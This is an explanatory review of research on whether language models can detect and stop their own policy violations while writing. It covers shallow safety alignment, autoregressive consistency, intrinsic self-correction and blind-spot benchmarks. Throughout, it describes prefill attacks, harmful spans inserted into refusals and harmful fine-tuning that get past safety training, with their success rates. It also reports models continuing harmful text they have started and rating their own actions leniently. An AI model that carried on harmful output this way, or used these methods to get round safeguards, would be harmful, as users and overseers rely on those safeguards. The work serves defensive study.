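# Can Language Models Catch Their Own Policy Violations While Generating?

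## How a response is generated and why a violation tends to continue

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which their developers train to follow a policy, a set of rules for what a model may write or do. Despite this training, a model sometimes starts to write something the policy forbids, such as instructions for a weapon or a stranger's home address. Because it writes piece by piece, a model that detected the violation in time could stop, or repair what it had written, before the response was complete. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on how it generates text.

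### Tokens, turns and hidden states

The pieces are tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* splits the sentence "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!".

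At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability goes to " Paris" and a little to words like " a" or " located". The software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_{:t}$ the first $t$ tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product of these single steps:

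$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{:t})$$

In ordinary generation, the software can't remove a token after picking it, and every later token depends on that choice. A model can still plan ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, chose a rhyme word before starting the line that would end with it. When the researchers suppressed the planned word "rabbit" inside the model, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

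A chat is also one long text, laid out like a script. Software labels each message with a role, so the user's turn might contain the question "At what temperature does ethanol boil?" and the assistant's turn the answer. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* shows that every reply starts from a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Someone with access to the raw input can therefore write the first words of the assistant's turn, called a prefill, and let the model continue from them. Prefills have innocent uses, such as supplying an opening bracket to make it likely that the model will answer in a structured format, and they are also a common way to test safety training.

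The model receives the same tokens whether it generated them or someone else inserted them, but inserted tokens may be ones it would never have chosen. Researchers therefore distinguish on-policy text, which the tested model generated, from off-policy text, which came from another model or a person. "Policy" here is a term from reinforcement learning and doesn't refer to a developer's policy. Much of the evidence on how violations continue uses off-policy text.

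Before predicting the next token, the model computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. The hidden state at the end of "How do I pick a lock?" might encode the topic, that the text is a question, and some information about whether the request is suspicious. To test whether hidden states encode harmfulness, researchers collect them from many harmful and harmless texts and train a linear probe to distinguish the two. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers and compares it with a threshold.

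OpenAI publishes its policies as the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) reorganises the document around five values, including harm minimisation. When a request conflicts with the policy, a model usually responds with a short refusal such as "I cannot fulfill your request."

### What it takes to catch a violation

"Catching" a violation involves four steps, any of which can fail while the others work. The model, or whoever is checking it, has to recognise that the text breaks the policy. Something then has to signal the violation, in words or in a form software can act on. Generation has to stop or the text has to change. Finally, the violating text must not reach the user.

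It is well documented that a model can recognize a harmful request without acting on that recognition. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used linear probes on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In many poorly aligned models, the probes found a strong intention to refuse throughout the chain of thought, but it dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Anthropic found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku acted on the recognition, but late. A disguised request led the model to begin writing dangerous instructions. It had registered the danger well before it changed course, but features promoting grammar and self-consistency pushed it to finish the sentence. It wrote "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions" only when it started a new one.

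According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's interface returns a special stop reason when a classifier halts a response for a policy violation. When the model itself declines, the refusal comes as ordinary text, so a program that checks only the stop reason will miss it.

Many applications stream responses, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. Anthropic bills customers for "the output already streamed" when a refusal arrives mid-response, so some text has already left the company's servers by then. An operator can hold the text back until a check has finished, but this makes the reply slower.

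An internal check relies on the generating model itself, and there are three ways to build one. The model can interrupt itself, either by breaking off in its own words or, if it has been trained to backtrack, by emitting a signal that withdraws what it has written. The operator can also pause generation, show the same model the draft, and ask for a yes-or-no verdict on whether it breaks the rules. Or the operator can use a probe to read the model's hidden states instead of its words.

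Self-interruption requires the model to recognise a violation, signal it and change course, even though the text it has just written makes it more likely to continue. If the operator asks the model for a verdict, the model only has to recognise the problem and admit it, because software can stop the response. A probe requires only recognition, so it could still detect a violation when the model's intention to refuse collapses just before the answer and the model fails to interrupt itself. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes this last approach. It inserts a fresh assistant marker partway through a response and reads the hidden state there, which separates harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the state at the last generated word, including after long harmful prefills. An external monitor, by contrast, is a separate model or classifier that reads the prompt, the output or both, and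 can block the output regardless of how the generating model judges it.

### Shallow safety alignment

Self-interruption is the only one of these checks that we might expect from ordinary safety training alone, since a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests might also refuse three sentences into a harmful response.

The standard explanation for why a violation tends to continue is that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and named the problem shallow safety alignment. They studied small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each in a base version without safety training and an aligned version with it. Their main test set was HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions.

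The aligned Llama's refusals were very uniform, beginning with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The researchers then gave a similar opening to base models, which had no safety training. Without it, base Llama produced harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions and base Gemma for 85.4%. When responses started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, because the models had learned from human text how a sentence with that opening continues.

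A second measurement compared the aligned and base models position by position. The tool was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. Given a harmful answer, at each token $k$ the researchers computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $\pi$ stands for each model's next-token distribution and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before position $k$. The divergence was large at the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, in other words, the aligned model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Behaviour matched. With five tokens of a harmful answer as a prefill, the aligned Llama's attack success rate (the share of attempts that end in a harmful response) was 42.1%, and with forty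 tokens 57.0%.

There is also interventional evidence. Fine-tuning the aligned Llama on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated this with a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens of each response close to their original distribution, the rate rose only to 4.6%. This difference is hard to explain unless the original fine-tuning raised the rate mostly by changing those first few tokens.

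Training can change the opening of a reply and leave the rest mostly untouched, because the model rarely learns from replies that begin harmfully and then recover. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies, and people don't naturally write examples that start on a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model earns rewards for its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what follows one. In the extreme case, suppose training cuts the probability of the first harmful token to 0 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole harmful answer then has probability 0, which satisfies the training objective even though nothing past the first token has changed.

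The remedy in the same paper was to write the missing examples and train the model on them. Each paired a harmful request with up to the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, followed abruptly by a refusal. With 256 such examples, plus ordinary ones to preserve the model's other behaviour, the success rate of the forty-token prefill fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

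### Autoregressive consistency

A refusal in the training data may run to hundreds of tokens, and this account doesn't explain why the later ones affect the model so little when it trains on all of them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes autoregressive consistency as a reason. An autoregressive model predicts the next token from the previous ones, and autoregressive consistency is its tendency to continue along whatever branch the text has already taken. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of responses if, for every response and every small number $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$.

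Now consider a refusal as a training example. Training adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to how much an adjustment would raise the probability of the correct token. If the base model has read "I cannot fulfill" and already gives " your" a probability of 99%, there is hardly anything left to raise. The room for improvement lies at the start, where the base model might well have written "Sure" or "Step 1". For a refusal token $r_{t+1}$ at a position beyond $t_c$, Lyu and colleagues prove

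$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r_{t+1} \mid x, r_{:t})\big\| < \frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The left side is the size of the training signal from that token, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $C$ limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to changes in $\theta$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the right side is about $0.14\,C$, and it goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The theorem shows that the signal stays small at late positions over many training steps, so the trained model ends up close to the base model there. The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one.

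This fits the earlier explanation. Ordinary training data contain no refusals after harmful openings, and a model learns little from the later parts of the refusals they do contain. This also helps explain the recovery examples, since the base model assigns a low probability to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, so the training signal there is strong.

Lyu and colleagues measured how consistent real models are by recording next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the actual next token rose steeply after the first positions and then settled at around 0.5. That is high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do equally well, but far below $1 - \epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$. They present it as support for a softer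 version of the assumption.

The gap matters because at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $2C$, which rules out nothing, since the gradient of a log-probability can never exceed $\sqrt{2}\,C$. A direct calculation supports a weaker claim: the signal from a token with probability $p$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,C$, so the maximum for a token at 0.5 is half that for a token with probability near zero. But signals of that size could still add up over a few hundred late tokens. The mechanism is plausible and its direction is right, but the theorem can't show whether it is strong enough to produce such a sharp concentration on the first few tokens.

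The theorem's most obviously idealised assumption is near-certainty about late tokens. It also requires smoothness conditions and a learning rate that shrinks as the number of training steps grows, which in effect limits how far training can move the model. It assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens. It describes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its updates. The theorem also doesn't determine how large $t_c$ is, so the "few" in "a few tokens deep" rests on measurement.

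If consistency is the cause, it should be possible to derail a model anywhere in a response, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful span partway through a refusal. The aligned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B models abandoned the refusal and continued the harmful text in more than 75% of cases, so a good start offers little protection later in the response.

The team then trained models to resist the attack. For each example, they tried 32 positions in a refusal, chose the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained the model to return to refusing from there. The table gives the range of attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat across harmful spans of 25 to 100 tokens, after each of three kinds of further training.

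| Further training | Harmful span inside a refusal | Harmful prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6–85.8% | 75.3–84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful prefills | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst insertion | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |

Training on prefills only partly helps with insertions. Training on insertions nearly closes that gap and handles prefills about as well as prefill training does, though on Gemma-2-9B it did somewhat worse on prefills (13.8–29.2%, against 7.1–22.6% for prefill training). In both cases, longer harmful spans remain harder to recover from.

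These figures need some caution because the scoring was crude. An attack counted as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens. A harmless or garbled continuation would therefore count as harmful. Harmful text that followed a refusal phrase would count as safe, and the training teaches the model to produce refusal phrases. A more reassuring test used 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own scoring procedure. The success rate of a standard automated attack fell from 34.5% for the original model to 2.5% after the training.

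The harmful spans were also off-policy, meaning the model had not generated them itself, and a model presumably seldom inserts a harmful sentence into its own refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku's delayed change of course is useful here because the model had written that text itself. In a follow-up they describe as preliminary, Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the same pull towards consistency with what has been started can also continue a mistaken refusal. When asked in an unusual spelling how to detect a bomb, Haiku began to refuse, and then finished the sentence as if the user had asked how to create one.

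### How far this still holds in 2026

Shallow alignment apparently persists in open-weight models newer than Llama-2 and the first Gemma models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that prefills were consistently effective against all the major current open-weight models they tested, though some reasoning models were partly resistant. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls deep alignment an open challenge. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts that the evidence fits the shallow-alignment hypothesis in selected models and settings, but warns against concluding that post-training affects only style.

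Some recent methods move the change to other parts of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies. The divergence from the model without this training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so the method still relies on a judgement made before the answer begins. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains the model's reasoning instead, and reports a high divergence from the base model that persists through both the reasoning and the answer on safety data, with little change on general data. However, a high divergence 200 tokens into a response shows only that the trained model would continue differently from the base model at that point. Finding out whether it would stop requires a test on generated text.

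## Asking a model to revise its answer without outside help

The simplest way to test whether a model can recognise faults in its own text when asked is to let it finish an answer, show it that answer and ask for a better one. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside feedback, tools or correct labels. Because the revision happens after the answer is finished, it protects a user only if the operator holds back the draft. The test also doesn't show whether a model would correct itself unasked within a single response.

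Most of the evidence comes from maths, logic and general-knowledge questions, where researchers can score the revised answer against a known one.

### Why the early gains vanished

By 2023, several papers had reported that models improved after reviewing their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated some of these experiments with a three-step protocol. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers again given that feedback. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-70B. The benchmarks included GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

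The earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model never revised an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues first reproduced the gains under this rule. They then removed the rule, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy with up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, labels decide when to stop | Revised, no labels |
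|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When labels are used to revise only the wrong answers, revision can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, so even random guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, and GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of the questions wrong. Suppose a program replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the untried options and stopped when the label showed the answer was correct. In two rounds it would fix half of the errors and reach 87.9% accuracy, close to the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached by revising its own answers with labels.

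Testing a model with labels can still give an upper bound on how well it revises without them. *More Yap Less Meaning (2026)* uses labels this way for small models, on the reasoning that a model that fails to improve with them will also fail without them.

Without labels, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than a wrong one right. Llama-2's accuracy fell much further, from 62.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. They also tried other wordings of the review request, but even the best one for GPT-4-Turbo lowered its score by half a point on each benchmark after two rounds.

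Some earlier gains from revision were due to a poor first prompt. On a task that involves writing text with specified words, the Self-Refine method had reportedly raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements properly in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this a general standard in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* A fair test starts from the best first response the model can produce with the same information it will have when revising. They found no major work that met this standard and showed models successfully correcting their answers on general tasks using feedback they were prompted to give themselves. Models could improve an answer when they received reliable feedback, so the bottleneck was producing that feedback.

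Removing toxic content is a popular test of self-correction, but in several experiments the researchers asked for harmless text only at the revision stage. A model that then removes toxic content from its draft has followed a new instruction, but it hasn't necessarily caught a mistake.

Kamoi and colleagues allowed exceptions for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check the names one at a time.

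### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the review prompts had caused much of the loss in accuracy. Asking a model to "find problems" suggests that there are some. With that wording, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.9% to 66.3%. A more balanced prompt, asking whether the answer was correct or incorrect, still lowered it to 72.6%. When they asked only whether the response was the most appropriate answer, accuracy was 76.0%.

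They also set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. GPT-3.5 lost its ability to self-correct as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 was hardly affected. Temperature can't explain the whole dispute, because Huang and colleagues had already set it to zero for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and accuracy still fell.

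With neutral prompts and zero temperature, all four models in the main experiment improved by an average of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. So careful prompting mostly stopped revision from doing harm and restored only a small ability to correct answers. Even this may be hard to reproduce for policy checks, because a request to compare a draft with a policy has to mention a possible violation, the kind of hint the neutral prompts avoided.

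### Counting repairs and losses

A single accuracy figure hides how often revision helps and how often it harms. Suppose that, as shares of all questions, $WC$ is the share of answers that go from wrong to correct, $CW$ the share that go from correct to wrong, and $CC$ the share that are correct both times. Accuracy is $CC + CW$ before revision and $CC + WC$ after it. Subtracting one from the other gives

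$$\text{net gain} = WC - CW$$

The net gain from revision is zero both for a model that never changes an answer and for one that corrects a tenth of its answers and makes another tenth wrong, so net gain alone does not distinguish these behaviors.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, reported both terms for newer models. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro (version 3 on some tasks and 2.5 on others), all at zero temperature. There were six benchmarks:

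- SAT, a set of logic problems described below.
- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, some multiple-choice and some not.
- The multiple-choice, text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.
- The word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames.

The BBEH and HLE experiments used the same three steps as Huang and colleagues. The SAT and game experiments used two, with the model reviewing and revising its answer in a single step.

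A SAT problem consists of many short clauses, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and the model has to find values that satisfy all of them. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only means reading through the clauses. This is how Claude Haiku 4.5 did, in percentage points of all questions:

| Benchmark | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
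| SAT | 17.9 | 0.0 | +17.9 |
| BBEH, not multiple choice | 9.9 | 6.8 | +3.1 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 12.75 | 13.25 | −0.5 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0 | 8.5 | +2.5 |

On SAT, Haiku corrected almost three-quarters of its wrong answers and didn't make any of its right answers wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, it corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers and made well over a third of its right answers wrong. It changed many answers there but was apparently poor at identifying which ones needed changing.

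The contrast held for the other models. None lost more than 2.1 points of correct answers on SAT, and all five improved significantly, with Mistral Large going from 34.6% to 65.0%. Most results on BBEH and HLE were also positive. For example, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0% on BBEH questions that aren't multiple choice. So the general claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper no longer holds, though their diagnosis still fits the cases where revision fails.

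Stav and colleagues then had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy it was to verify answers to each of BBEH's 23 sub-tasks. Sub-tasks rated easier to verify tended to have larger average gains from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. Revision raised scores by 7.9 points on sorting words, which the raters found fairly easy to verify, and lowered them by 4.3 on recommending films, which they found very hard to verify. Gains also tended to be larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.54. The largest gain, 16.2 points, was on logic puzzles that scored low for verifiability and very high for reasoning.

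Averaging over models tends to strengthen such correlations. For individual models, the correlation with verifiability ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Haiku. The correlation also comes from comparing existing tasks, and nobody varied a task's verifiability while keeping the rest of it the same.

The SAT gains may somewhat overstate the models' ability to catch errors, for two reasons. First, the review prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one, while the first prompt only asked it to analyse the formula and give a solution. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, the first attempt should have had the same advice. Second, Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computing time. Huang and colleagues did so on GSM8K, where taking the most common of three independent answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5% without any review.

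In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. There are many reasonable clues and no single correct one. When asked to review its clue, Haiku replaced it 98.7% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the problem seems specific to one model on one task. It is still worth watching for in policy checks, which often have no single right answer either.

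### Moral self-correction

Researchers have separately studied whether models can correct bias and toxicity. This work began with *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which tested Anthropic models of up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One test question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab, then asks which of them wasn't comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell.

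The researchers asked the model to avoid stereotypes and to reason about how to do so before answering. This cut the largest model's bias score by 84%. The ability appeared at 22 billion parameters in these models, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction (2024)* later found it in a model with 3.8 billion. The request could also make a model overcorrect. In a test about admitting students to a law course, the largest model went from favouring white students by 3% to favouring Black students by 7%.

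The request in these experiments came before the answer, so the models weren't correcting anything, despite the name. In Kamoi and colleagues' terms, the request was a better first prompt. The results show that a large model has learned what a stereotype is and can avoid one when told to, but not that it would detect one in a draft.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, had Mistral-7B, a small model without safety training, revise its own text over several rounds. They gave it text openings that tend to produce toxic continuations. Measured toxicity fell from round to round. But when they read the responses to 300 of these openings, they found that the model usually kept the toxic phrase and added milder text after it. In one response, a goalkeeper called her opponents "a bunch of cowards". In the next round, the model repeated the sentence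 and added that she had apologised.

The researchers trained a toxicity classifier and measured how closely the hidden states matched its toxic direction, on a scale from 0 to 2. The hidden states barely changed: from layer 23 onwards, values across all rounds ranged from about 0.98 (best) to 1.03 (worst). They proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, in that the model finds a shortcut to more acceptable wording without recognising what was wrong. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction (2025)* also attributes moral self-correction to shallow heuristics.

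The repeated phrases are better evidence for this than the hidden states. Small differences in hidden states can carry a lot of information. In the same study, the researchers could use them to predict, with 88% to 98% accuracy, whether one instruction would succeed on the bias questions where another had failed. When they put the correct answer into the instruction in another test, the model answered every question correctly, yet its hidden states still registered bias. So a hidden state can register bias or toxicity simply because the text contains it, whether or not the model is about to act on it.

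Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*. They gave the model two responses from the same series of revisions and asked it to pick the less toxic one. If revision worked because the model recognised toxicity, it should have picked correctly at least as often as revision reduced toxicity. Mistral-7B did not, and two other small models showed a similar pattern. However, many of the pairs were probably close to a tie, since revision only lowered Mistral's average toxicity score from 0.053 to 0.043. With written feedback from a larger model, the score fell to 0.022.

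### Which policy rules a model can check

Revision may work better on policy violations than on maths. Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one to begin with, which is a serious objection for maths problems. For policy violations, a plausible answer is that a model can detect that a request is harmful and still continue because of the text it has already written. A separate review gives it a chance to act on what it detected.

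*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Each model received a list of ten or twelve principles before its first answer, which meets the fairness standard. It then scored its own draft from 1 to 5 on each principle and revised it only if a score fell below 3. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, judged the results. On one set of prompts, the violation rate fell from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 4.0% to 2.9% for Mistral-7B.

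Many of these violations may have been omissions, though. One principle required a historical parallel from a non-Western context, which a model can supply by adding a sentence. To repair a response that contains weapon instructions, a model has to remove text, which Mistral-7B failed to do with the toxic phrases. Bell and colleagues also think their judge probably favoured responses that explicitly list the principles.

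Policy violations are also much rarer than wrong answers to hard questions, and this changes the accounting. If a share $v$ of drafts break the policy, and revision repairs a share $r$ of those and introduces a violation into a share $s$ of the others, then

$$\text{net reduction in violations} = v\,r - (1-v)\,s$$

With $v$ at 1% and $r$ at 80%, the reduction disappears once revision adds a violation to about 0.8% of the compliant drafts. Revision can also turn a useful answer into a needless refusal, which this formula does not count.

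Bell and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. They adapted Self-Refine to their principles and compared it with their own method on GPT-4.1-mini. On the difficult principles, one cycle of the adapted method cut violations from 7.7% to 1.8%. On the familiar principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model already followed well, violations rose from 0.27% to 0.60%. Their own method, which skips revision when the scores are good enough, had a violation rate of 0.20% on these principles. The last three rates correspond to four, nine and three violations in 1,500 judgements, so chance could easily explain the differences.

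None of these studies compares revision across different kinds of policy rule. What follows is an inference from the results on verifiable tasks.

Some rules, like the clauses of a SAT problem, are easy to check. A reader can tell from the text alone, often line by line, whether a model has printed a phone number, quoted a confidential prompt or replied in a language other than English. Revision should work best on rules like these and spoil few good drafts. But operators need the model's judgement least for these rules, because ordinary software can enforce many of them. The model would be more useful for rules that are easy to check but hard to program, such as never stating a dose for a prescription drug. A reader can recognise a dose in the text, but a doctor can express one in more ways than a programmer is likely to list.

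Other rules depend on facts outside the response or on weighing one consideration against another. How much an explanation of a chemical reaction helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows and could find elsewhere. Checking each sentence separately isn't enough, because harmless steps can add up to a harmful procedure. Deciding whether a joke about a public figure is satire or harassment also takes judgement. On rules like these, I expect revision to look more like Haiku's results on multiple-choice BBEH, with many changes and little net gain. A model's tendency to rate its own actions leniently could make the results worse.

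People don't agree well on such questions either. A follow-up paper, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), asked 162 people which of two responses better followed a set of principles. An individual agreed with the majority of the others only 52% to 73% of the time, depending on the test. Without a settled answer, it is hard to tell whether a revision improved a draft or made it worse.

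In the same study, models trained to critique and revise their drafts followed unfamiliar principles better than models only prompted to do so. The training didn't make them better at refusing harmful requests. On HarmBench, with no principles in the prompt, the attack success rate was 7.5% both before and after training.

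## Whether models correct their own text without being asked

An operator who asks a model to review a response prompts it to look for faults. The model gets no such prompt while it is still writing, so it has to stop on its own. This is hard to observe in ordinary use because good models answer most easy questions correctly and have nothing to correct. Researchers have therefore created the faults themselves, either by inserting wrong text into a response or by altering the model's hidden states so that it drifts off topic.

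The experiments cover mathematics, logic, factual questions and topic drift. None tests whether a model stops when it is breaking a policy, but they can still show whether models interrupt themselves at all and what makes them do it.

### The same mistake in two places

A model that leaves a mistake uncorrected may be unable to recognise it, or may be able to recognise it but continue anyway. To distinguish these cases, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presents the same mistake in two conditions, changing only its role label. In one, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3.", and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer is prefilled in the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. In the paper's printed example, the model corrects the user and explains addition at some length, but when the same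 sentence appears in its own turn, it ends the response without correcting it.

The benchmark has three parts:

- 286 trivial questions, such as the one above or which letter comes after A.
- 1,313 grade-school maths solutions from GSM8K, into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake.
- 448 solutions to harder maths problems, with mistakes that language models had really made.

Another model judged whether each continuation reached the correct answer. If $A_{\text{own}}$ is the share of correct answers when the mistake is in the model's own turn, and $A_{\text{user}}$ the share when it is in the user's message, then

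$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

The blind spot is zero if the model recovers equally often from mistakes in the user's turn and in its own, and one if it never recovers from mistakes in its own turn. On the GSM8K problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the mistake was in the user's turn and 65.5% of the time when it was in the model's own. Its blind spot is therefore $1 - 0.655/0.974 \approx 0.328$, or 32.8%.

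Sonnet 4's average blind spot over the three parts was 41.4%. Its largest, 57.2%, was on the trivial questions. It corrected almost every mistake by a user there, so missing knowledge can't explain why it corrected fewer than half of those in its own turn. Across 14 open-weight models that answer without reasoning first, the average blind spot was 64.5%, but the models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Meta's Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the mistakes in its own turn and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. Four models that Tsui also tested on logic and on keeping track of objects had an average blind spot of 62.8%.

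Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can be large even when the difference between the two recovery rates is small. On the harder maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 18.1% of the user's mistakes and 2.0% of its own. Its blind spot was 89%, but the difference was only 16 percentage points.

The comparison also favours the user's message for a reason that has little to do with detecting errors. When replying to a user, the model starts a new turn and can solve the problem again without ever finding the mistake. In its own turn, it has to break off despite the tendency of autoregressive generation to stay consistent with earlier text. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role label from the position of the text, and makes claims only about conversational role, not about whether a model recognises its own authorship. The model isn't asked for a verdict in either condition,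 so this also differs from self-attribution bias, where a model rates its own actions too leniently.

### "Wait" and training on corrections

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's own turn and let the model continue, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average share of correct answers across the 14 models.

| Position of the mistake | Trivial questions | Grade-school maths | Harder maths |
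|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. So the models could often correct their text but didn't start doing so unprompted. "Wait" probably helps in two ways. It stops the model from ending its turn, and it usually introduces a change of mind in human writing, so a model that tends to continue text consistently becomes more likely to write a correction.

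All of these samples contained a mistake, so the experiment can't show what "Wait" does to correct text. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide some evidence on this in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, answer 500 maths problems many times during training, then queried it again with an added cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Across 320,000 pairs of answers, the answer changed from wrong to right in 50,574 and from right to wrong in 23,500.

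However, the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. About 23% of the wrong answers became right, and about the same share of the right ones became wrong. If those rates held for 10,000 responses of which only 100 contained an error, the cue would correct 23 and spoil nearly 2,300. A stronger model would presumably spoil far fewer, and some of the changes came from random sampling, but an operator who added "Wait" to every response would need to measure how many correct responses it spoiled.

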